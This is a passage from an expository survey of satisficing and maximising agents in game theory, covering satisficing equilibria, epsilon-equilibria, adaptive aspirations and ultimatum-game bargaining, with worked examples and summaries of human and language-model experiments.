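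The result holds less reliably when firms differ. A firm that earns less than its partner has below-average profits even if every market colludes, so it keeps experimenting. In one example, Dixon restores collusion from most starting points by giving the weaker firm a lower aspiration.

### One maximising firm

All of Dixon's firms satisfice. He comes closest to modelling maximisers in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where dissatisfied firms always switch to their best response, which is defection. Markets that already collude keep colluding, but no others start. Dixon notes that the theorem holds again if these firms have any chance, however small, of choosing cooperation instead, though reaching cooperation may take a very long time. If an experimenting firm cooperates 1% of the time, a market where both firms defect takes about 10,000 rounds on average to reach cooperation.

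A true maximiser would defect even when it was doing well. Suppose one firm considers only the current round and therefore always defects. Its partner never reaches the economy's average, so it keeps choosing at random. As a result, the partner averages 1 and the maximiser 3.5. All the other markets still end in collusion, because one market has almost no effect on the economy's average.

The maximiser then earns less than the normal profit of 4, so on Dixon's account the capital market should eventually replace its managers. The threat of replacement weakens as maximisers become more common. If a share m of markets contains one maximiser each, the average profit is 4 - 1.75m. Once m passes two sevenths, the average falls below 3.5 and the maximisers are safe from replacement. Firms in the remaining markets still collude, because 4 is above average and 2 is below it.

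A patient maximiser would do less damage because it would cooperate with a willing partner, as it does with a learning satisficer. It would then behave like any other colluding firm.

One maximiser could do much more harm if firms aspired to the highest profit any firm has achieved instead of the average profit. Dixon says his result fails in that case. In an economy where every market colludes, a single defection would raise the highest profit from 4 to 5 and leave every colluding firm dissatisfied. If those firms then experimented at random, only an eighth of markets would be cooperating at any one time, and average profit would fall to 2.5.

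## Equilibrium when some players satisfice and others maximise

The learners and firms in the last few sections settle on actions by trial and error. Game theorists often leave out the search and look for combinations of actions that every player would accept once it knew what the others were doing. If all the players maximise, these combinations are the Nash equilibria. If some satisfice, more combinations qualify, and which ones qualify depends on how the satisficers define "good enough".

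### Settling for a top-k action

Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, define it by rank. With the other players' actions held fixed, the rank of a player's action is

1 + the number of its other actions that it would strictly prefer.

A best response has rank 1. Each player i has a number kᵢ, and a combination of actions is a k-satisficing equilibrium if each player's action has rank kᵢ or better. If every kᵢ is 1, this is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. A maximiser has kᵢ = 1 and a satisficer has kᵢ of 2 or more, so the same definition applies to games with both.

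An agent can behave like a satisficer without setting itself a standard. Suppose it has ten possible actions but time to evaluate only nine, and it picks the best of those nine. It will always take its best or second-best action, and it may believe it is optimising.

Raising any player's kᵢ keeps all the existing equilibria and may add new ones, so replacing a maximiser with a satisficer never removes an equilibrium, though the reverse change can.

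### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein introduced this game in 2012. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The best response is to request one less than the other player, unless the other player requests 11, in which case it is to request 20. Two maximisers have no pure equilibrium, because at least one of them would always gain by changing its request.

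Now let one player maximise and let the other accept its second-best action.

1. If the satisficer requests any number from 12 to 20, the maximiser requests one less.
2. Against a request of 12 or more, the satisficer's best action is to undercut and its second-best is to request 20. Against 11, its top two are 20 and 19.
3. The satisficer has just been undercut, so its own request is in its top two only if it is 20.
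4. If the satisficer requests 11, the maximiser requests 20. The satisficer's top two are then 19 and 20, so 11 isn't good enough.

In the only equilibrium, therefore, the maximiser requests 19 and the satisficer requests 20, which pays them 39 and 20 respectively. The satisficer could get 38 by requesting 18, so requesting 20 is its second-best action and pays just over half as much as its best. However, 20 is its security level, the most it can guarantee itself.

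In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, people tended to make high requests, which fits satisficing equilibrium with k up to 4. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the game's mixed Nash equilibrium and several other models fit the same data.

### What one maximiser changes

Pradelski and Tarbush work out other games for two players with the same k. Pairing a satisficer with a maximiser gives very different results.

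In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 11. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. In Double or Dozen, each player names a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get double that number. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 12, and the other gets its own number.

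| Game | Two satisficers, k = 2 | One maximiser, one satisficer with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 20 and 20, or 19 and 20 | maximiser 19, satisficer 20 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | any matching pair, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4 | both 2, or maximiser 2 and satisficer 3 |
| Double or Dozen | both 10 | none |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | every combination | maximiser defects, satisficer does either |

Two satisficers in the Traveler's Dilemma can both name 11 and get 11 each. A maximiser would undercut 11 with 10, and 11 would then be only the satisficer's fifth-best action. The same happens at every high number, so the satisficer ends up with 2 or 0. In Double or Dozen, two satisficers get 20 each, but a satisficer and a maximiser have an equilibrium only if the satisficer accepts even its ninth-best action out of ten. The satisficer would then name 2 and get 2, while the maximiser would name 1 and get 13.

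A satisficer with k = 2 accepts its two highest-ranked actions, which rules out eight actions out of ten but none in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there are only two. The satisficer therefore accepts cooperation even though it is the worse action. The maximiser defects, so there are two equilibria. In one, both players defect and get 2 each. In the other, the satisficer cooperates and gets 0, while the maximiser gets 5. Lowering the cooperator's payoff from 0 to -1,000 would make no difference, since cooperation would still rank second.

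### Nearly all large games have an equilibrium

Pradelski and Tarbush's main theorem is that nearly all games with many players have a combination of actions in which one player takes its best or second-best action and everyone else best responds. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. By contrast, only about 63% of large games have a pure Nash equilibrium.

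The proof treats the players' preferences as if someone had drawn them at random. Suppose there are n players, and player i has mᵢ actions. A given combination is a Nash equilibrium if every player happens to rank its own action first, which has probability

1/m₁ × 1/m₂ × … × 1/mₙ.

There are m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ combinations, so a random game has one pure Nash equilibrium on average. Whether one combination is an equilibrium is nearly independent of whether another is, since two combinations affect each other only if they differ in a single player's action. The number of equilibria therefore roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. With a mean of 1, the chance of no pure equilibrium is e⁻¹, or about 37%.

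If any one player may take its second-best action, the average number of equilibria rises to n + 1. For each of the n players, the combinations in which that player ranks its action second and everyone else ranks theirs first add 1 to the average. The chance of having no equilibrium falls to about e⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾.

Pradelski and Tarbush bound the approximation error using the Chen–Stein method. With two actions per player, their bound is about 0.1% for 30 players and 2% for 25, but it exceeds 100% for ten players and so guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the lack of an equilibrium in Double or Dozen, which has only two players.

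The theorem also doesn't show in advance which player will have to settle for second best. If the satisficers are fixed before anyone sees the game, the same method gives lower figures. Pradelski and Tarbush report the 86% below, and the two rows after it follow from their formula.

| Who may satisfice | Average number of equilibria | Large games with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1 | 63% |
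| one named player, top 2 actions | 2 | 86% |
| one named player, top 3 actions | 3 | 95% |
| two named players, top 2 actions each | 4 | 98% |
| any one player, top 2 actions | n + 1 | nearly all |

The relevant figure for one known satisficer among maximisers is 86%. This is a share of all possible games, with every set of preferences counted equally, whereas the games that people and firms play have much more structure.

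A separate theorem uses such structure and holds for any number of players. Suppose all the combinations of actions can be put in one common order, and each player i always ranks an action fewer than kᵢ places lower than the common order does. Then a k-satisficing equilibrium exists, because at the top combination in the common order, every player's action ranks first in that order, so player i ranks it kᵢ-th or better.

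In Pradelski and Tarbush's example, firms in an industry choose between production processes and prefer the ones that use less congested inputs. If each firm also slightly prefers to share a process with a particular competitor, a pure Nash equilibrium may no longer exist, but there is still an equilibrium in which every firm takes its best or second-best action.

### Precision, convergence and tests

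Pradelski and Tarbush also measure precision, the share of action combinations that the concept rules out, because a solution that allowed nearly every combination would exist in nearly every game. With ten players, ten actions each and k = 2 for everyone, a random game has an average of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equilibria among ten billion combinations.

They also claim that precision is high in nearly all large games, even if players avoid only their worst action. They state this for any number of actions, but it can't hold if the number of actions grows much faster than the number of players. With ten players and 1,000 actions each, avoiding the worst action rules out only 1% of combinations on average. With two actions each and k = 2 for everyone, precision is zero.

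Pradelski and Tarbush describe a process by which players might reach an equilibrium. Each player wakes up at random times and keeps its action if nothing has changed since it last woke. Otherwise, it picks one of its top kᵢ actions against the others' current actions, each of which has some chance of being picked. In nearly all large games with a limited number of actions, this process eventually settles on a satisficing equilibrium.

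This theorem requires every player to have a k of at least 2, so it doesn't cover a group that includes a maximiser. Play still settles in the 11–20 game, however. Requesting 20 is one of the satisficer's top two actions whatever the maximiser requests, so eventually the satisficer requests 20, the maximiser answers with 19, and the satisficer happens to choose 20 again. Both then stay put, because the rule is that a player doesn't switch when nothing has changed. Without this rule, the satisficer would keep switching between 18 and 20, because both are good enough against 19.

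The theory is also testable. If a player faces the same request of 20 on three occasions and answers with 19, then 20, then 18, these can't all be among its top two actions, so the observations refute k = 2. Pradelski and Tarbush give an efficient algorithm that checks a set of observations in this way and can find the smallest k consistent with them. They know of no suitable data yet, partly because most laboratory games have too few actions (in a game with two actions, no observation could refute k = 2).

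### Settling for a small loss

A player can instead use payoff to measure how far it is from its best option. In an ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. This applies the first section's threshold, within ε of the best option, to a game. For a maximiser, ε = 0.

Rank and payoff can favour opposite outcomes. In the 11–20 game, suppose the largest loss the satisficer will accept, relative to its best reply, is at least 8 but less than 18. In the only equilibrium with a maximiser, the maximiser then requests 11 and the satisficer requests 12, which pays them 31 and 12. The satisficer's request ranks ninth out of ten, but it loses only 8, because the most it could get against 11 is 20. If the maximiser requested 19 and the satisficer 20, the satisficer's request would rank second, but it would lose 18.

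Radner applied the idea to industries in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). His firms choose how much to produce in each of a known number of rounds, and are content to get close to their best response. Radner found that if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, there are equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms compared with the number of rounds, every equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

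The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a small tolerance can have such a large effect. Earlier sections assumed the game had no known last round, but here both players know it lasts exactly 100 rounds. As *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes, every Nash equilibrium of such a game leads to defection in every round, so two exact maximisers get 200 each.

If a satisficer with a tolerance of 0.03 per round plays Grim against a maximiser, a single defection permanently ends the satisficer's cooperation.

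| Maximiser's plan | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Defect from round 1 | 5 + 99 × 2 = 203 |
| Defect from round 99 | 98 × 4 + 5 + 2 = 399 |
| Always cooperate | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Defect only in round 100 | 99 × 4 + 5 = 401 |

The maximiser cooperates until the last round and then defects. Suppose it would also defect for the rest of the game if the satisficer defected first. The satisficer gets 99 × 4 + 0 = 396. Its best reply would be to defect first, in round 99, and get 98 × 4 + 5 + 2 = 399. By accepting a loss of 3 points, or 0.03 per round, the satisficer ends up with 196 points more than a maximiser would get in its place.

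The maximiser's threat to retaliate lowers the tolerance the satisficer needs to keep cooperating. If the maximiser cooperated for 99 rounds whatever the satisficer did, the satisficer could get 497 by always defecting, and would need a tolerance of about 1 per round to keep cooperating.

Planning to stop cooperating earlier doesn't reduce the satisficer's loss. If it intends to cooperate only up to round 50, the maximiser defects in round 50, and the satisficer still loses 3 compared with defecting in round 49. So the same tolerance supports cooperation of almost any length, much as in Radner's cartels. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the loss would be 0.003 per round.

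The loss looks small because the satisficer averages it over the whole game before play begins. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) uses a stricter test, in which a player's actions must be within ε of a best response at the moment when it could deviate. One way to apply this test is to average the satisficer's loss over the remaining rounds. The loss is then 1.5 per round in round 99 and 2 in round 100. A plan of this kind can support mutual cooperation for 71 rounds if the tolerance is 0.1, but for only one round if it is 0.03. A satisficer that will reconsider later is therefore a much less reliable partner than one that commits at the start.

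Conlon (1996), in *Cooperation for pennies*, proved a stronger result for "smooth" games, roughly those where payoffs change gradually with the players' actions. A very small ε can support full cooperation until very near the end, and behaviour near the end hardly depends on the size of ε. However, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that exact maximisers can also cooperate in a long game with a fixed end if there is slight uncertainty about what the players know about the number of rounds. Cooperation in such a game therefore doesn't prove that anyone is satisficing.

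### Any choice rule as a player

Cleo Nardo (2023), in *Game Theory without Argmax*, generalises these definitions by treating a player as any rule that takes the outcome of each option and returns the set of options the player might choose. For a maximiser, this set contains the best options. For a satisficer, it contains every option at least as good as a fixed default, which Nardo calls the anchor. For a quantiliser, it contains the options in some top fraction. A combination of actions is an equilibrium if each player's action is in the set its rule returns, given what the others do.

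The earlier standards are special cases. For example, accepting the top two of ten actions is the same as accepting the top 20% if all actions count equally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a satisficer whose anchor is cooperation accepts both actions, so a maximiser may exploit it, while a satisficer whose anchor is defection accepts only defection.

Two players' rules combine into a single rule that returns their equilibria, so a pair of agents can count as one player in a larger game. But the pair may lack properties that both members have. Two maximisers in the Prisoner's Dilemma choose mutual defection, which no maximiser of their joint interests would choose. In Matching Pennies, the heads-or-tails game mentioned earlier, each maximiser has a best reply to whichever side the other player shows, but the pair has no pure equilibrium.

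A commenter asked whether this was mathematically trivial, and Nardo agreed but said it helped justify the definition. That seems fair. The framework lets us state questions about mixed groups precisely, but all its predictions come from the rules we put into it.

Nardo's most speculative example pairs a maximiser that takes the other player's action as given with a satisficer that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. The example assumes that the two are almost certain to choose alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the satisficer therefore compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Its anchor is cooperation, so only cooperation is good enough. The maximiser defects. Nardo gives this pair of actions as the only equilibrium, but another commenter pointed out that it contradicts the assumption that the players choose alike. The commenter is right, and no pair of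 actions meets all the conditions. If the anchor were defection, either action would be good enough for the satisficer, and mutual defection would meet all the conditions.

### Weighing benefits against costs

*Satisficing Equilibria* (Stirling, Goodrich and Packard, 2002) presents a much older theory with a similar name. It calls an option good enough if its benefits at least make up for its costs, regardless of its rank or distance from the best option. An equilibrium also requires that no other option offer more benefit at no extra cost, or less cost with no loss of benefit. The paper argues that Simon's aspiration levels are arbitrary, and that among several agents, what satisfies one may depend on what satisfies another.

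Each option gets a share of one unit of benefit and a share of one unit of cost. It is good enough if

benefit share ≥ b × cost share,

where a higher b puts more weight on avoiding costs. If b is 1 or less, at least one option always qualifies, since the benefit shares and the cost shares both add up to 1. Simon's rule offers no such guarantee.

In Stirling and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, benefit means a short sentence for oneself and cost means long sentences for the group. Two numbers describe the players' shared attitude. The first, d, is the cost share of mutual cooperation, which is high when the players want to go their separate ways. The second, v, is the cost share of mutual defection, which is high when they are willing to take risks for a better joint result. The sum of d and v is at most 1, and the two outcomes in which only one player defects split the remaining cost equally.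 Stirling and colleagues then derive benefit shares of v for mutual cooperation and 1 - v for mutual defection.

With b = 1 and d + v below 1, the pair as a group accepts mutual cooperation if v is at least d, and mutual defection if v is at most 1/2. Each player on its own cooperates if v is above (1 + d)/3. For example, if d = 0.2 and v = 0.3, the group accepts both outcomes, but each player on its own defects because v is below the threshold of 0.4. If v rises to 0.45, each player cooperates.

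Stirling and colleagues see it as an advantage that the players' attitudes affect the result, since people cooperate fairly often in single-round experiments. But their players cooperate partly because they treat the other's sentence as something to avoid, so the model changes what they want as well as how much is enough. The two numbers also describe both players at once. An ordinary selfish maximiser doesn't share the attitude, so it would defect, and a satisficer that cooperated because v was high would get 0.

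### What an equilibrium leaves open

Several of these games have more than one equilibrium, and the definitions don't determine which one is played. A satisficer facing a maximiser in the Prisoner's Dilemma may get 2 or 0, depending on how it breaks a tie, which its standard doesn't specify. Pradelski and Tarbush say that predicting play in the Traveler's Dilemma would need a theory of selection, and that it is also an open question where the values of k come from. If a satisficer's k rises with the complexity of the game, a maximiser could gain by making the game more complicated.

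The definitions also assume that the maximiser takes the satisficer's action as given, although a maximiser that knows the satisficer's rule may be able to influence that action. In the 11–20 game, suppose the maximiser must announce its request first. Against another maximiser, it should announce 20 and get 20, because the other will undercut any request above 11. Against a satisficer with k = 2, it can announce 19. The satisficer then chooses between 18 and 20. If it chooses 20, the maximiser gets 39. If it chooses 18, the maximiser gets 19, one shekel less than it would get by announcing 20. Announcing 19 therefore gives the maximiser a higher expected payoff if the satisficer has more than a 5% chance of choosing 20.

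## Bargaining with someone who accepts any good enough offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. The responder either accepts, and both get their shares, or refuses, and both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest amount possible.

A threshold improves the responder's position. Suppose the sum to be split is 100 and the responder accepts any offer of at least t. A maximising proposer that knows t offers exactly t, because a lower offer would be rejected and a higher one would leave it with less. With t = 20, the proposer keeps 80 and the satisficer gets 20, whereas a maximising responder would get 1 if offers must be whole numbers.

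This responder follows a slightly stricter rule than Simon's. If it wants 20 and the offer is 10, neither accepting nor refusing is good enough, and refusing pays less. Simon's house seller turns down a low bid because another buyer may come along, but the ultimatum game has no second offer, so the responder has to keep to its cut-off even though this costs it money.

If u is the responder's payoff, a proposer that maximises u, M(u), offers all 100, while one that minimises it, M(-u), offers less than the threshold so that the responder refuses. If the rules set a minimum offer of 10, M(-u) can still leave the satisficer with 0 by offering 10, which a maximising responder would accept. A satisficing proposer that wants at least 60 for itself could offer anything from 20 to 40.

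### When the proposer doesn't know the threshold

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40. Its average is still 20. An offer x of up to 40 is accepted with probability x/40, so the proposer expects

(100 - x) × x/40.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 22.5 |
| 20 | 50% | 40 |
| 30 | 75% | 52.5 |
| 40 | 100% | 60 |
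| 50 | 100% | 50 |

The best offer is 40, twice what the proposer would offer if it knew the threshold was 20. Raising the offer by 1 leaves the proposer with 1 less if the responder would have accepted anyway, but it makes losing the whole deal less likely. Every responder in the range gets 40, including one who would have accepted an offer of 0.

If the range of thresholds extends higher, the proposer no longer offers enough to satisfy every responder. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best offer is 50, and half the responders refuse it.

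Uncertainty can also hurt the responder. Suppose the threshold is either 10, with a probability of two thirds, or 40. The average is again 20. An offer of 10 gives the proposer ⅔ × 90 = 60 on average, and an offer of 40 gives it 60 for certain. If the lower threshold becomes even slightly more likely, the proposer offers 10. Responders with a threshold of 40 then get nothing, and the others get 10, half of what they would get with a known threshold of 20.

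### High, believed and hard to lower

If the proposer is a maximiser that knows the responder's threshold, a higher threshold is always better for the responder, as long as it leaves the proposer something. A responder known to insist on 99 gets 99, because the proposer prefers 1 to 0. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom of choice in this way.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested advance commitment in bargaining between people. When only the responder could commit in advance to refusing low offers, they had the same incentives as the proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game. Responders used this power, but demanded less than theory predicts and less than proposers usually demand for themselves.

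The proposer also has to know the threshold before making an offer. Suppose a responder raises its threshold from 40 to 60, and the proposer hears of this with probability q. If the proposer hears, it offers 60; otherwise it offers 40 and the responder refuses. The responder now averages 60q, so it gains from the change only if q is above two thirds. At q = ½, the responder averages 30 instead of 40, and the proposer 20 instead of 60. Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, studied this problem in an experiment that varied the chance that the second player would see the first player's demand. A second player who didn't see it had to make their own demand.

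Even a threshold that the proposer knows about does little to help a responder who will abandon it. Refusing an offer of 10 leaves the responder with 0, so a proposer that expects the responder to give in will offer 10. Simon's aspiration level falls when good alternatives are scarce, and here the proposer controls how scarce they are. In *Ultimatum Concession Bargaining*, Felli, Güth and colleagues let both sides concede in stages, with proposers raising binding offers and responders lowering binding thresholds. Each side then has a reason to wait for the other to concede first.

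Two bargainers who each insist on a minimum reach no deal if their minimums add up to more than the amount being divided. If that amount is 100, a responder that insists on 60 still reaches agreement with a maximising proposer, which settles for 40. With a satisficing proposer that insists on 50, the responder gets nothing. A fixed minimum is therefore most useful against a maximiser, which accepts any deal that leaves it with more than nothing.

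People do ask for too much. Keser, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Bargaining and the Role of Negotiators' Competitiveness*, let responders request a share before the proposer made an offer. Highly competitive responders made excessive requests and earned less. Highly competitive proposers also earned less, because they made lower offers, which responders refused more often. Competitiveness isn't the same as maximising, though, and a maximiser would have made the most profitable request.

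### When both sides' aspirations adapt

The thresholds so far were fixed before the bargaining began. In *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, Napel (2002) asked what happens when two satisficers bargain repeatedly and both learn what to expect. Napel had in mind habitual bargaining, such as flatmates dividing chores.

The minigame reduces the ultimatum game to two offers. A high offer gives both players 2, and the responder always accepts it. If the responder accepts a low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1, but if it refuses, both get 0.

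Both players use the learning rule of Karandikar and colleagues, in which a disappointed player may switch actions and random shocks occasionally raise or lower aspirations. As in the S-algorithm, aspirations adapt more slowly when λ is higher.

Without shocks, the pair always settles into one of three habits: an equal split, an unequal split or permanent disagreement. In each, both players expect exactly what they get. Napel proves that if shocks are very rare and aspirations adapt very slowly, disagreement almost disappears in the long run. A player that expects 0 and gets 0 is content, but a small upward shock to its aspiration makes it try its other action. Then either the proposer makes a high offer or the responder accepts a low one, and both players do better than they did under disagreement.

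In theory, either of the two efficient splits can prevail, depending on how large the shocks at each can be. If shocks at the equal split can be large and those at the unequal split are always small, the pair spends nearly all its time at the unequal split, since only a large shock can break a habit. If the sizes are the other way round, the equal split prevails. If shocks of any size can happen at both, the pair moves back and forth between them. Two maximisers who reasoned the game through would always choose the unequal split.

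In Napel's main simulation, λ was 0.8, each player had a shock about once in 20 rounds, and even a very disappointed player repeated its action at least 70% of the time. The proposer made the high offer in about 62% of rounds. The responder accepted a low offer in 37% of rounds and refused one in 1.5%. On average, the proposer got about 2.3 and the responder 1.6.

### Who gives way first

Conflict arises when the proposer wants more than 2 and the responder wants more than 1, because no outcome gives both enough. For example, if their aspirations are 2.5 and 1.5, and the proposer keeps making low offers that the responder refuses, both get 0, so both aspirations fall.

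If λ is 0.9 for both, the proposer's aspiration drops to 1.82 after three refusals while the responder's is still 1.09, so only the equal split now satisfies both. If the proposer's λ is 0.98 instead, its aspiration is still 2.31 after four refusals, but the responder's has fallen to 0.98, so only the unequal split satisfies both. Slow adjustment prolonged the S-algorithm's losses against a constant defector, but it is an advantage here because the opponent's aspiration is falling too.

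Napel varied one characteristic at a time in simulations and found that a player's average payoff rises

- if its aspirations adapt more slowly;
- if it is more likely to repeat its action after a big disappointment;
- if it reacts more sharply to small disappointments;
- if its aspirations have larger or more frequent shocks.

If both players are stubborn, in the sense that a big disappointment makes them more likely to repeat their actions, they disagree more often and their combined payoff falls.

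More surprisingly, shocks benefit the player who experiences them, because they give it more chances to gain than to lose. When the pair is at the split that player likes less, an upward shock makes it dissatisfied and starts a fight it may win. When the pair is at the split it prefers, a downward shock usually has no effect, because the player is still content and its partner doesn't notice.

### Training a responder to accept less

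A maximising proposer could decide never to make a high offer. Suppose the responder is used to getting 2 and its λ is 0.8. After four refusals in a row, its aspiration falls to 0.82, and a low offer is good enough. Once the responder has tried accepting one, it goes on accepting until a shock raises its aspiration. Compared with the equal split, the proposer loses 2 with each refusal and gains 1 with each accepted low offer, so a patient proposer eventually gains more than it loses. There is some risk that the responder's aspiration will fall almost to 0 during the refusals, leaving it content with nothing. Napel suggested testing people against satisficing machines, and noted that the people might discover the machines' "inherent exploitability".

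The full game allows a finer choice of offers, which makes it easier to see when training the responder is worthwhile. Suppose a responder refuses anything below its aspiration and counts a refusal as a payoff of 0. If the proposer always offers exactly the aspiration, the aspiration never changes. To lower it, the proposer has to provoke a refusal. With an aspiration of 40 and λ = 0.9, the proposer loses 60 from one refusal, but the aspiration falls to 36, so the proposer can keep 4 more in every later round.

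If the proposer's discount factor is δ, another refusal is worth provoking as long as the aspiration is above

100(1 - δ)/(1 - δλ).

With δ = 0.99 and a starting aspiration of 40, the best plan depends heavily on how quickly the responder adapts.

| λ | Refusals the proposer provokes | Offer from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9.2 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 16.7 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 40 |

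The slowest responder is safe because training it takes too long, even if it doesn't understand what the proposer is doing or intend to resist it.

The evidence on whether people can be trained to accept low offers is mixed. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against strangers. Responders were more likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been smaller, as expected if low offers reduce aspirations. But with experience, they became more likely to refuse low offers, the opposite of what a trainer would want. Cooper and Dutcher concluded that a taste for reciprocity, meaning rewarding kind treatment and punishing unkind treatment, fits the data better than adaptive learning. These experiments don't test training directly, because no proposer could play against the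 same responder for long.

*Satisficing and fairness in ultimatum bargaining game experiments* (2002) is more favourable to satisficing. It used a model in which players' aspirations adapt, and found that between 77.7% and 96.7% of the behaviour in a well-known four-country experiment was consistent with it. However, the model takes the players' initial aspirations as given, and these can already reflect a sense of fairness.

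### What people accept

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) collected 75 results from 37 papers, all from experiments with real money. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the sum and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Responders refused less often when the share offered was larger. In the first ultimatum game experiment, in 1982, offers averaged 36.7%, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

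*Social preferences across different populations* reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less. A selfish proposer who offers 20 out of 100 therefore keeps the other 80 less than half the time, for an average below 40. An equal split earns close to 50 because nearly everyone accepts it, so a proposer can make a generous offer out of self-interest.

Average offers varied widely between studies. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite one in Peru with an average offer of 26% and one in Japan with 51%, though these had only 21 and 11 participants. Across all the results, refusal rates varied much more than offers.

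Responders also refused less often when the total was larger, as we would expect if their thresholds are partly fixed amounts of money rather than purely shares of the total. Someone who wants at least $5 needs half of $10 but only a twentieth of $100.

In some of the experiments, responders had to name their lowest acceptable offer before seeing the proposer's offer. These responders were less willing to accept a given offer, and proposers offered them more. This fits the earlier argument about commitment, since a responder who has named a minimum can't lower it when the offer arrives. Oosterbeek and colleagues mention another explanation, that naming a minimum makes people think more about fairness.

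Human thresholds may not be simple cut-offs. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 20,000 observations from classroom experiments. Responders accepted equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones, whereas a satisficer with a threshold of 30% would accept both without hesitation. *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game* (2020) models refusal as a mixture of dislike of inequality and frustration at getting less than expected. The expected amount resembles an aspiration level, and the experiment tried to increase it by raising what the responder would have got if the proposer had not made a greedy demand.

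Researchers have also begun to measure the thresholds of language models. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model to state the smallest part of $100 it would accept. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) presents actual offers, repeats each setup 100 times, and takes the threshold to be the lowest offer the model accepts more than half the time. The second method tests what the model does, but it uses only whole-number offers and totals of 2 to 10 units, so with a total of 2 the only possible offers are nothing, half and everything. A model also loses no money by refusing, and Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded human experiments with this flaw.

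### Do people who maximise bargain differently?

Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, developed a psychological questionnaire to measure how far a person tends to maximise. People rate their agreement with 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements cover habits such as looking out for a better job while content with the present one, rewriting letters to get the wording right, and holding high standards. High scorers count as maximisers and low scorers as satisficers, though Schwartz and colleagues stress that the difference is one of degree.

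In one study, 84 students played the ultimatum game as proposers against a computer that imitated earlier human responders. In each round, the student proposed how to split a sum of between $8 and $15. Ten rounds followed the usual rules, and in ten others the computer revealed afterwards the lowest offer it would have accepted. That minimum varied from 13% to 57% of the sum.

The students offered half in 53.4% of rounds and less than half in 37.3%. Maximisers as a group were no more likely than satisficers to offer less than half, but among the 35 men analysed, those with higher maximising scores did so more often. Maximisers and satisficers differed most clearly when the computer revealed its minimum.

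| | Offered less than half, minimum hidden | Offered less than half, minimum revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisers | 35.9% | 48.1% |
| Satisficers | 39.4% | 32.2% |

Schwartz and colleagues had predicted the result in the first row. A proposer who finds out that a lower offer would have worked can regret being too generous, and they expected maximisers to mind this more. They hadn't predicted that satisficers would become more generous. They suggested that people who value fairness may enjoy an equal split more when they know they could have taken advantage. Maximisers were also less satisfied with their results, particularly in rounds where the computer accepted.

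None of this shows whether satisficers accept lower offers, because every student was a proposer. The bargaining study also appears to have no published replication. Other research on the trait covers shopping, health and job search. For example, *A New Look at the Impact of Maximizing on Unhappiness* cites a finding that graduates with high maximising scores got starting salaries 20% higher than those with low scores, but were less satisfied with their jobs. The high scorers may have searched more widely without bargaining any harder.

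The score is also a fairly weak guide to what people do in any particular area. In *Yes! Maximizers Maximize Almost Everything*, it correlated with maximising in five areas of life, but only at 0.19 to 0.29, the lowest being for finance. *Are maximizers really unhappy?* questions the assumption that maximising and satisficing are opposite ends of one scale.

How analytically people think comes closer to separating the two kinds of responder. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* found that more analytical people are more willing to accept unfair offers, as a money maximiser would be. It links refusal to quick, intuitive thinking. If that is right, a human responder's threshold is often a gut reaction. That would make it hard to lower, and therefore useful against a proposer who knows about it.
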